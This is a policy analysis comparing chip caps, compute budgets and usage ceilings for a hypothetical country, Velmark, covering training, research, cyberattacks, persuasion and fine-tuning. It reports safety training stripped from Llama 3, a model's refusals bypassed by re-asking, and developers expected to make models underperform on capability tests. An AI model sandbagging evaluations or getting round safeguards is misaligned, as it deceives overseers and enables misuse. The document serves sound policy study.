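If Velmark used all 438 million chip-hours, its account would show the same total whether it trained one model of 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 63 models of 10^25 FLOP each, or none because its companies only served customers.

Forecasters also need an assumption about this concentration. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses the largest model share, the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the biggest run. At a share of 5%, up to 20 developers could each train a model of the largest size. If Velmark used its whole budget for training, its largest model would be trained with 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP at a 50% share, which is above California's threshold, or 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP at a 5% share, which is below it.

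The largest run's share of the budget can also rise while the total stays flat. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that bigger clusters will take longer to build, which would slow the growth of developers' total computing, but notes that developers may keep increasing their largest runs fivefold a year. If Velmark's largest run started at 5% of a fixed budget, it could grow at that rate for almost two years before it used the whole budget. Other governments watching only the national total would see no change, so a limit on individual runs needs records of individual jobs.

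### How developers divide their computing

The training run that produces a finished model takes a fairly small part of a developer's computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. For OpenAI they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai they took total spending from stock-market filings. They then estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used to train each released model and assumptions about efficiency and the price of a chip-hour.

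| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments at various sizes, generating training data, and models the companies never released. MiniMax's figure is the least certain because about 40% of its final-run spending went to one video model, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%.

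These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu caution that shares of FLOP would differ. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Shares of spending are the better guide for a budget in rated chip-hours, since such a budget counts the same amount for each hour however efficiently the chip is used.

Serving customers takes much of what is left. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. It spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the total at $6.8 billion. In the first half of 2026, most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute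 bill went to R&D and less than a third went to serving customers, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

If Velmark's companies followed OpenAI's pattern, they would use half their computing for R&D and a tenth of that half for final training runs. Those runs would total 22 million chip-hours a year across all models. At 40% efficiency that is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, one-twentieth of what the budget permits. The country could comply with its budget for years without training any model with close to 10^26 FLOP.

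A government that wanted one very large model could quickly free up computing power for it by ordering its companies to stop experimenting and serving customers. A budget large enough for a normal AI industry would therefore also allow a training run twenty times larger than that industry would usually attempt. A smaller budget would reduce the largest possible run, but it would also cut the computing power available to everyone else by the same proportion.

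### Whether limits on computing slow research

Much of the AI research into better ways to train models consists of running experiments. Individual experiments are often small, so a limit on how many chips can run at once barely hinders them. Velmark's researchers could run thousands one after another. A budget might slow them because it limits the total compute available over months or years. How much it would slow them depends on whether they can make up for the missing compute with cleverness, extra staff or other people's results.

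The spending figures are the main evidence that they can't. All three companies spent several times as much on other R&D computing as on their final runs. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, says this is because a developer wants to know that it has the right algorithm before it commits to an expensive run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they are behind the leaders and could copy what worked. It also argues that copying helps the leaders, since they can read the smaller companies' papers and study their open models.

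MiniMax, however, gave final runs more than twice OpenAI's share, which fits the idea that a follower needs fewer experiments. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a technique called distillation. Z.ai fits the pattern less well, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in capabilities, and thinks much of China's progress comes from distillation and from algorithms that Americans discovered. If so, limiting Chinese research computing would do little to slow that part of China's progress.

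The growth of research computing gives a rough test of whether discoveries come in proportion to it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity, including the part for customers, grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. If discoveries had kept pace, algorithms should have started to improve far faster over those two years. Some recent evidence suggests faster improvement, but nothing close to 17-fold, so each extra experiment probably adds less than the one before. If so, halving Velmark's research computing would reduce its progress by less than half.

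Computing seems to be a real limit on research at the frontier and a weaker one for countries that can follow others. Spending alone can't establish more than that, because it shows what companies chose to buy, not what they would have discovered with less computing. A government could respond to a budget by hiring more human researchers, whose work uses no chip-hours until they run an experiment. It couldn't get around the budget as easily with AI researchers, because the chip-hours they use would count.

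OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 35 times Velmark's cap. Even if Velmark gave half its chips to research, it would have 25,000, against several hundred thousand at OpenAI. Velmark could concentrate a year's computing on one large model, but it couldn't run as many experiments as OpenAI.

### Research that continues while training stops

A treaty might limit large training runs but not experiments. Lifland argues that this would work poorly because algorithms would keep improving during the delay. The result would be what he calls a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that developers could apply all at once when the restrictions end. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year ban, the first run of 10^26 FLOP afterwards would match a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the old algorithms. Lifland also worries that other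 countries could steal the improvements in the meantime and use them first.

The argument depends on research continuing at nearly its old speed. Without large runs, researchers couldn't test how their ideas work at full scale, so some of the improvements they had saved up would probably work less well than expected. But the final run takes such a small share of computing that banning it would free few chips and stop few experiments, so some overhang seems very likely.

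Lifland would therefore restrict research directly, for example by capping AI R&D at 10% of a company's computing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out a more detailed version. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable, including experiments, training and the AI systems that help with research.

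For Velmark, 5% of the budget is 22 million chip-hours, or 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the budget would. Even if Velmark secretly put both amounts into one model, it would reach 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, less than half of what its chips could do in a 90-day run under the cap alone. Applying such shares to a national budget would limit both research and the largest training run without taking computing away from customers.

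Under a 5% limit alone, a company can double its research by doubling its chips. Combining the limit with a fixed national budget also corrects this weakness, because 5% of a fixed budget is a fixed number of chip-hours.

Unlike a plain budget, this approach requires somebody to decide what each job was for. The AI Futures Project tries to make this easier by having companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used those hours to improve its products would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. The rule could backfire if companies respond by keeping their best models out of safety experiments, so the proposal starts with a minimum of 5% and raises it to 25% only if the research stays useful. Work for customers also needs a rule, because a company could have an outside partner generate training data and send it back. The proposal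 would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' exchanges.

The AI Futures Project's simplest option is to require that 100% of computing serve outside customers, which amounts to a pause. It concedes that even then, companies might generate data in advance for later use, and human researchers would continue to make models cheaper to run. It also admits that a constant percentage causes most of the delay while models are still relatively weak, though the group would prefer the delay to come later. It warns that if an international agreement collapsed, a large stock of computing that had been kept away from research could cause very rapid progress.

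### Shrinking the budget as algorithms improve

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation a developer needs to reach the same capability about threefold a year. At that rate, Velmark's fixed budget of 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to 1.9 × 10^27 of today's FLOP after one year and 5.7 × 10^27 after two.

Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the limit. If other governments want to keep Velmark behind the leading developers, a fixed budget may be enough, because the leaders benefit from the same algorithms and have also been adding computing power. If they fear a specific capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the leaders' progress is irrelevant, and a fixed budget would only delay Velmark's ability to train a model with that capability.

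The rate of algorithmic improvement is uncertain. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues used a figure from image recognition, where algorithms improved 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. They suspected that other algorithms were improving faster. Epoch AI estimates threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. MIRI also cites threefold, but adds that newer data appear to show a much faster trend.

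Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Most estimates focus on the main stage of training, where researchers can compare models fairly cleanly. They capture less of the gains from better data, reinforcement learning, or letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A treaty negotiator would want to include all of these, but nobody has a reliable number for the total.

To hold the effective size of Velmark's budget constant, the treaty would have to divide it by the improvement every year:

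| Improvement per year | Budget after 1 year (million chip-hours) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Chips that the third-year budget would run all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 219 | 110 | 55 | 6,250 |
| Threefold | 146 | 49 | 16 | 1,850 |
| Sixfold | 73 | 12 | 2 | 230 |

Errors in the assumed rate of progress compound each year. If the treaty assumes threefold annual progress and the real rate is sixfold, Velmark's effective budget doubles every year and is eight times too large after three years. If the real rate is twofold, its effective budget after three years is 30% of what the negotiators intended.

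No country is likely to accept the last two columns. After three years of threefold cuts, Velmark could use less than 4% of its own chips, and the other 48,000 would sit idle or run foreigners' workloads. A government that decided to leave the treaty could also use them, so a budget that shrinks this fast would need a shrinking cap on installed chips as well.

It would probably be better to shrink only the part of the budget for research and training. Suppose this part starts at 10%, or 44 million chip-hours. Cutting it threefold each year would leave 1.6 million after three years, enough for about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while Velmark's hospitals and businesses would keep the other 394 million. The cuts would still be severe for researchers. If most countries accepted the same limits, the cuts would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes them necessary. Cuts in one country would achieve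 much less, because its developers could still use algorithms from other countries.

MIRI would instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Under its draft, developers of monitored models could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect. If that worked, the thresholds wouldn't have to fall every year. But MIRI expects the agreement to take one or two years to start, and the restriction wouldn't affect progress made before then. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1's training after about 15 months. Inspectors would also have to recognise new algorithms in developers' code, which is far more intrusive than counting chip-hours.

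The treaty could also adjust the budget based on measurements rather than at a fixed rate. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments test companies' models, including unreleased ones, on a combined index of capabilities and change the permitted shares accordingly. For a national budget, an expert body could estimate each year how much computation a standard set of capabilities requires, and use the estimate to set the next period's budget. Developers with the best algorithms would have a reason to hide them from that body, and the AI Futures Project expects some companies to make their models underperform on the tests. It thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks. A treaty would still need a default cut for years when the experts can't agree, because developers could do more with an unchanged budget as algorithms improve.

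## Effects on running models and on capabilities that need little compute

Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips will hold. Hacking, propaganda and automated research all depend on how many copies are running and for how long, which are separate quantities:

copies at once = chips in use × copies per chip

total work = chip-hours × tokens per chip-hour

An installed-chip cap or a simultaneous-use ceiling limits how many copies of a model can run at once, because it limits the chips in use. A compute budget limits the total work, so with a budget alone, Velmark could spread its year's work over twelve months or do all of it in one month with twelve times as many copies.

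### How many copies Velmark could run

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for one day in February 2025, which DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives in English. DeepSeek served its models on an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each. They produced 168 billion tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the H800's 16-bit speed as 989 trillion operations per second, the same as an H100's, so each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. The calculation is:

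- 226.75 × 8 = 1,814 chips
- 168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds = 1.94 million tokens per second
- 1.94 million ÷ 21 tokens per second = about 92,600 copies at once, or 51 per chip
- 168 billion tokens ÷ (1,814 chips × 24 hours) = 3.9 million tokens per chip-hour

The table applies these rates to Velmark.

| | Cap: 50,000 chips for a year | Ceiling: 100,000 chips for 183 days | Budget alone: 608,000 chips for 30 days |
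|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at once | 2.6 million | 5.1 million | 31 million |
| Tokens per day | 4.6 trillion | 9.3 trillion | 56 trillion |
| Tokens in total | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 |

These figures are rough because serving speeds vary a lot. DeepSeek's chips averaged about 1,070 tokens per second each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports about 2,800 per H100 in a test with short inputs. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 116, with longer inputs and each user receiving 30 tokens per second.

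Each copy also needs more chips if it runs faster. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off in detail. When SemiAnalysis raised each user's speed from 30 to 100 tokens per second, output per chip fell from 116 to 26 tokens per second, so the number of copies per chip fell about fifteenfold.

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it generates, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of an A100 running a small model of 7 billion parameters. The chip can generate about 145 tokens per second for one user, although its arithmetic circuits could handle on the order of 10,000. Operators recover much of this lost capacity by serving many users each time the chip reads the weights, but each user then waits longer.

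This makes rated arithmetic speed a poor measure of how many agents a country can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their FLOP/s. Using that measure, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If Velmark replaced its chips at the same pace and stayed at 50,000 H100-equivalents, it could run about 1.8 times as many agents after a year. A treaty concerned with agents might need a second conversion ratio based on serving speed.

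### Cyberattacks

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

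At $5 per chip-hour, $168 would pay for about 34 chip-hours, or 2.2 chips for the length of the run. This is probably too high, because OpenAI's price presumably includes a profit. At the rate DeepSeek processed input and output tokens together, 73.1 million tokens would take about 4 chip-hours. Using the higher figure, Velmark could run:

- 23,000 attacks at once on its own 50,000 chips
- 46,000 at once under a ceiling of 100,000 chips
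- 279,000 at once for 30 days under a budget alone
- 13 million in a year under any of these limits, if it used its whole budget

The 23,000 attacks are about a hundredth as many as the 2.6 million copies in DeepSeek's service. OpenAI's model is probably larger, and a hacking agent keeps far more text in memory than a chatbot answering a short question.

Simultaneous capacity matters most for a surprise attack. Once defenders discover a technique, they can fix the weakness and warn others, so an attacker gains by hitting many targets before that happens. A long spying campaign depends more on total hours. A ceiling helps against a surprise attack, but 46,000 simultaneous attacks would still be a disaster if they worked as well as they did in the simulation.

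They might not. Zorz reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. More copies also help only if the model is good enough. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, and thousands more copies of it might have achieved nothing.

### Mass persuasion

Propaganda needs much less computing. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that ChatGPT messages average 4,000 tokens. Sending ten replies of that length to each of 10 million foreign voters would take Velmark 400 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's serving rate, that is about 104,000 chip-hours, or 0.02% of Velmark's annual budget. Its own chips could finish in just over two hours if all the conversations ran at the same time.

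The scarce resource in persuasion is people's attention, and neither a burst of computation nor a bigger compute budget would provide more of it. A limit low enough to prevent this campaign would shut down nearly everything else Velmark does with AI.

### Automated research

Epoch AI's article also estimates how many human workers OpenAI's models could match on tasks the models can already do. For 480,000 H100-equivalents used to run models, the estimate is about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Scaling this to Velmark's 50,000 chips gives about 730,000 workers, or 8.9 million during the 30-day burst.

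Even if Velmark used only a tenth of its chips to run models as AI researchers, it would have the equivalent of 73,000 researchers, while Epoch AI estimates that all the leading AI companies together have around 10,000 staff. The 73,000 figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 4,000 to 3 million. It also assumes that models can do everything a researcher does, which they can't yet.

Automated AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running the models themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million AI researchers at 50 times human speed, and 35% for their experiments. A FLOP-hour budget counts both uses, so it limits automated research better than it limits hacking or propaganda.

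A 30-day burst would help less with research than with cyberattacks, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

### More computing for each task

A developer can also use extra compute to let one copy of a model work longer. The model can then try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes, without any change to its weights. Recent experiments show that this makes models considerably better at hacking.

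In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave each model five attempts at every task, with token limits mostly far above those in published tests. When a model's working text grew too long, software replaced the older part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

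Their data include two sets of cyber tests. In 71 short exercises, models had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, using up to 50 million tokens. All ten models tested were still improving at that limit. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at that limit. The weakest had stalled early, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

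Two AISI articles, *More compute, more capability* and *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, give further results, which the table lists beside those of McFadyen and colleagues.

| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million | Length of task (in human time) that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 to 14 hours | AISI |
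| Short cyber tasks | 10 million to 50 million | Models solved about 8% of tasks only in this range | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Up to 100 million | No model finished with less than 30 million | AISI |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | Up 11.7 percentage points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | Up 0.3 percentage points | McFadyen and colleagues |
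| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | Up 0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. A model giving medical advice cannot check its work this way. Biological weapons work may be closer to medicine, since laboratory results take days or weeks, though none of these tests measured it.

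Attackers may also gain more than defenders from extra spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared a test of attacking with a test of investigating security incidents. Success at attacking rose with spending, but on the defensive test Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while costing less than some other models. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one pair of tests.

An important weakness of the cyber tests is that the software told models when they had succeeded, and a real attacker doesn't always get such clear feedback. But when McFadyen and colleagues also ran some of the benchmarks without feedback, extra tokens still helped with mathematics.

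No national compute limit could prevent anyone from giving a model 50 million tokens. AISI's runs with that token limit cost about $10 on average. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so 50 million tokens take at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.000005% of Velmark's annual budget. The budget affects only how many such attempts Velmark can make, and that number grows quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year.

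A national budget has an advantage over thresholds for training runs because it also counts the compute used to produce answers. A developer could stay below a training threshold by training with less compute and using more per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99% of a model's training compute.

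Suppose Velmark trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, and each task then takes 10^20 FLOP instead of 10^17. After about a million tasks, training and running this model will have used more of the budget than the model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have. The budget therefore limits this substitution when Velmark uses a model on a large scale, but a government that needs only a few thousand answers can avoid most of the training compute.

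The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s in the Keep the Future Human proposal also applies to running a single AI system. It could stop someone from using a large cluster to run one extremely fast system, but it wouldn't restrict running thousands of separate agents.

### Capabilities that need little compute

Some dangerous projects use too little computing for any national total to restrain them. One is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small, specially chosen set of data. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov described removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single chip. More ambitious fine-tuning still takes little computing compared with the original training, less than a tenth as much in three families of models that Pistillo and Villalobos examined.

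Distillation from a stronger model can take almost as little compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues taught an open model with 32 billion parameters to reason through problems, using 1,000 examples with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model in such ways can cut the compute needed for a new one up to tenfold.

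Keep the Future Human proposes adding the stronger model's training compute to the total for any model distilled from it. This makes sense for a limit on individual models, but a national budget would count the same training again each time someone distilled the model, possibly in a country that had no part in that training.

Specialised biological models can be small too. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, released in 2025, predicts and generates DNA sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per parameter per letter, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but they published the weights, so others could train the model further on those genomes.

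The table compares these examples with Velmark's annual budget of 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. It adds two general-purpose models with published weights, using estimates from Scher and colleagues. The first two FLOP figures assume 40% efficiency on H100s.

| Project | FLOP | Share of annual budget | Number that would fit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Llama 3 70B's safety training | 7 × 10^17 | 0.0000001% | 880 million |
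| Distilling s1 | 10^19 | 0.000002% | 63 million |
| Training Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 0.35% | 280 |
| Training DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 0.6% | 160 |
| Training gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 0.8% | 130 |

A budget a hundred times smaller would still allow one of the last three projects a year, and it would make no difference to the first two.

Velmark doesn't need to train a strong model if it can download one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimated that models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* had found that an open Chinese model matched Anthropic's June model on three harder simulated networks. The lag had hardly changed, but downloadable models had become much more dangerous.

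These models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attack at about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far than the others. Safeguards were little obstacle, since AISI just asked again a few times when V4-Pro refused a task. Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief wouldn't have to wait for an open model to match the stolen one.

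### Buying output from an online service

Velmark could also pay for answers from a model running on someone else's chips. Under the accounting rule adopted earlier, the chip-hours used count towards the provider's home state. If a Velmark agency bought a million runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's for $168 million, those runs might use 34 million chip-hours, none of which would appear in Velmark's account.

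A treaty could count the largest customers' use against their own states' budgets. The provider knows how many tokens it sold and could convert them to chip-hours using its average output per chip-hour. But a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses, say a million chip-hours a year, would let a customer run about 30,000 such attacks a year without reaching it. It would also miss distillation. Generating the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting would take only about 13,500 chip-hours, if the exchanges averaged 4,000 tokens and were generated at DeepSeek's speed.

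A model's provider is much better placed to stop misuse than the people who track compute under the treaty, because it can see what customers ask for, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It cannot do any of this when people run the model from downloaded weights.

### What else these cases need

A defender of compute limits could reply that they aren't meant to prevent every misuse. Scher and colleagues, for example, want to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, which they consider a threat to human survival. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of weaker AI. Their draft agreement also doesn't rely on totals alone, since inspectors would check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones.

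A budget that slows automated research and prevents a sudden twelvefold surge of agents is worth having, even if it can't stop one person with one chip. But governments shouldn't present it as protection against biological weapons or ordinary hacking, because voters and officials might then neglect measures that would help against those threats.

Several of those measures have to come before anyone publishes a model's weights, because published weights can't be recalled. Developers need to test for dangerous abilities with the large token limits that attackers would use. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, proposes requiring such tests and having providers declare the most computing a customer can use per request. For open weights, the proposal relies on model documentation, which won't restrain someone who ignores it. Stronger security at AI companies would make models harder to steal,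 and would matter more as the models improved.

For biology, developers can leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, and companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, which works however little computing the customer used. For cyberattacks, the main remedy is better defence. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive AI away from malicious users. If that is right, the months before open models catch up are mostly useful for fixing security weaknesses.

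### The three limits compared

The table assumes Velmark's cap of 50,000 chips, its annual budget of 438 million chip-hours and a ceiling of 100,000 chips, each applied on its own. "Partly" means a limit reduces the activity but still allows a dangerous amount of it.

| Capability | Installed-chip cap | Compute budget | Simultaneous-use ceiling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large training run | Partly restrained | Partly restrained | Partly restrained | Rented chips escape the cap, one run can use the whole budget, and a ceiling doesn't limit how long a run lasts |
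| Automated AI research over a year | Partly restrained | Restrained | Partly restrained | The budget counts AI researchers and their experiments wherever they run; the ceiling allows twice as many hours a year |
| Sudden surge of agents, such as 279,000 cyberattacks at once | Partly restrained | Missed | Restrained | The cap covers only chips at home, and the budget allows the surge for 30 days; the ceiling cuts it to 46,000 |
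| Cyber campaign lasting all year | Partly restrained | Partly restrained | Partly restrained | The budget still allows about 13 million attacks, and the other two limits allow at least as many |
| A single cyberattack | Missed | Missed | Missed | About 34 chip-hours are enough |
| Mass persuasion | Missed | Missed | Missed | Conversations with 10 million voters take 0.02% of the budget |
| Removing safeguards or distilling a small model | Missed | Missed | Missed | The documented examples took less than seven chip-hours |
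| Specialised biological model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Evo 2 took 0.35% of the budget |
| Small-scale use of open or stolen weights | Missed | Missed | Missed | Somebody else did the training, and a few chips can run the model |
| Output bought from a foreign online service | Missed | Missed | Missed | The chips are abroad, and the hours count towards the provider's home state |
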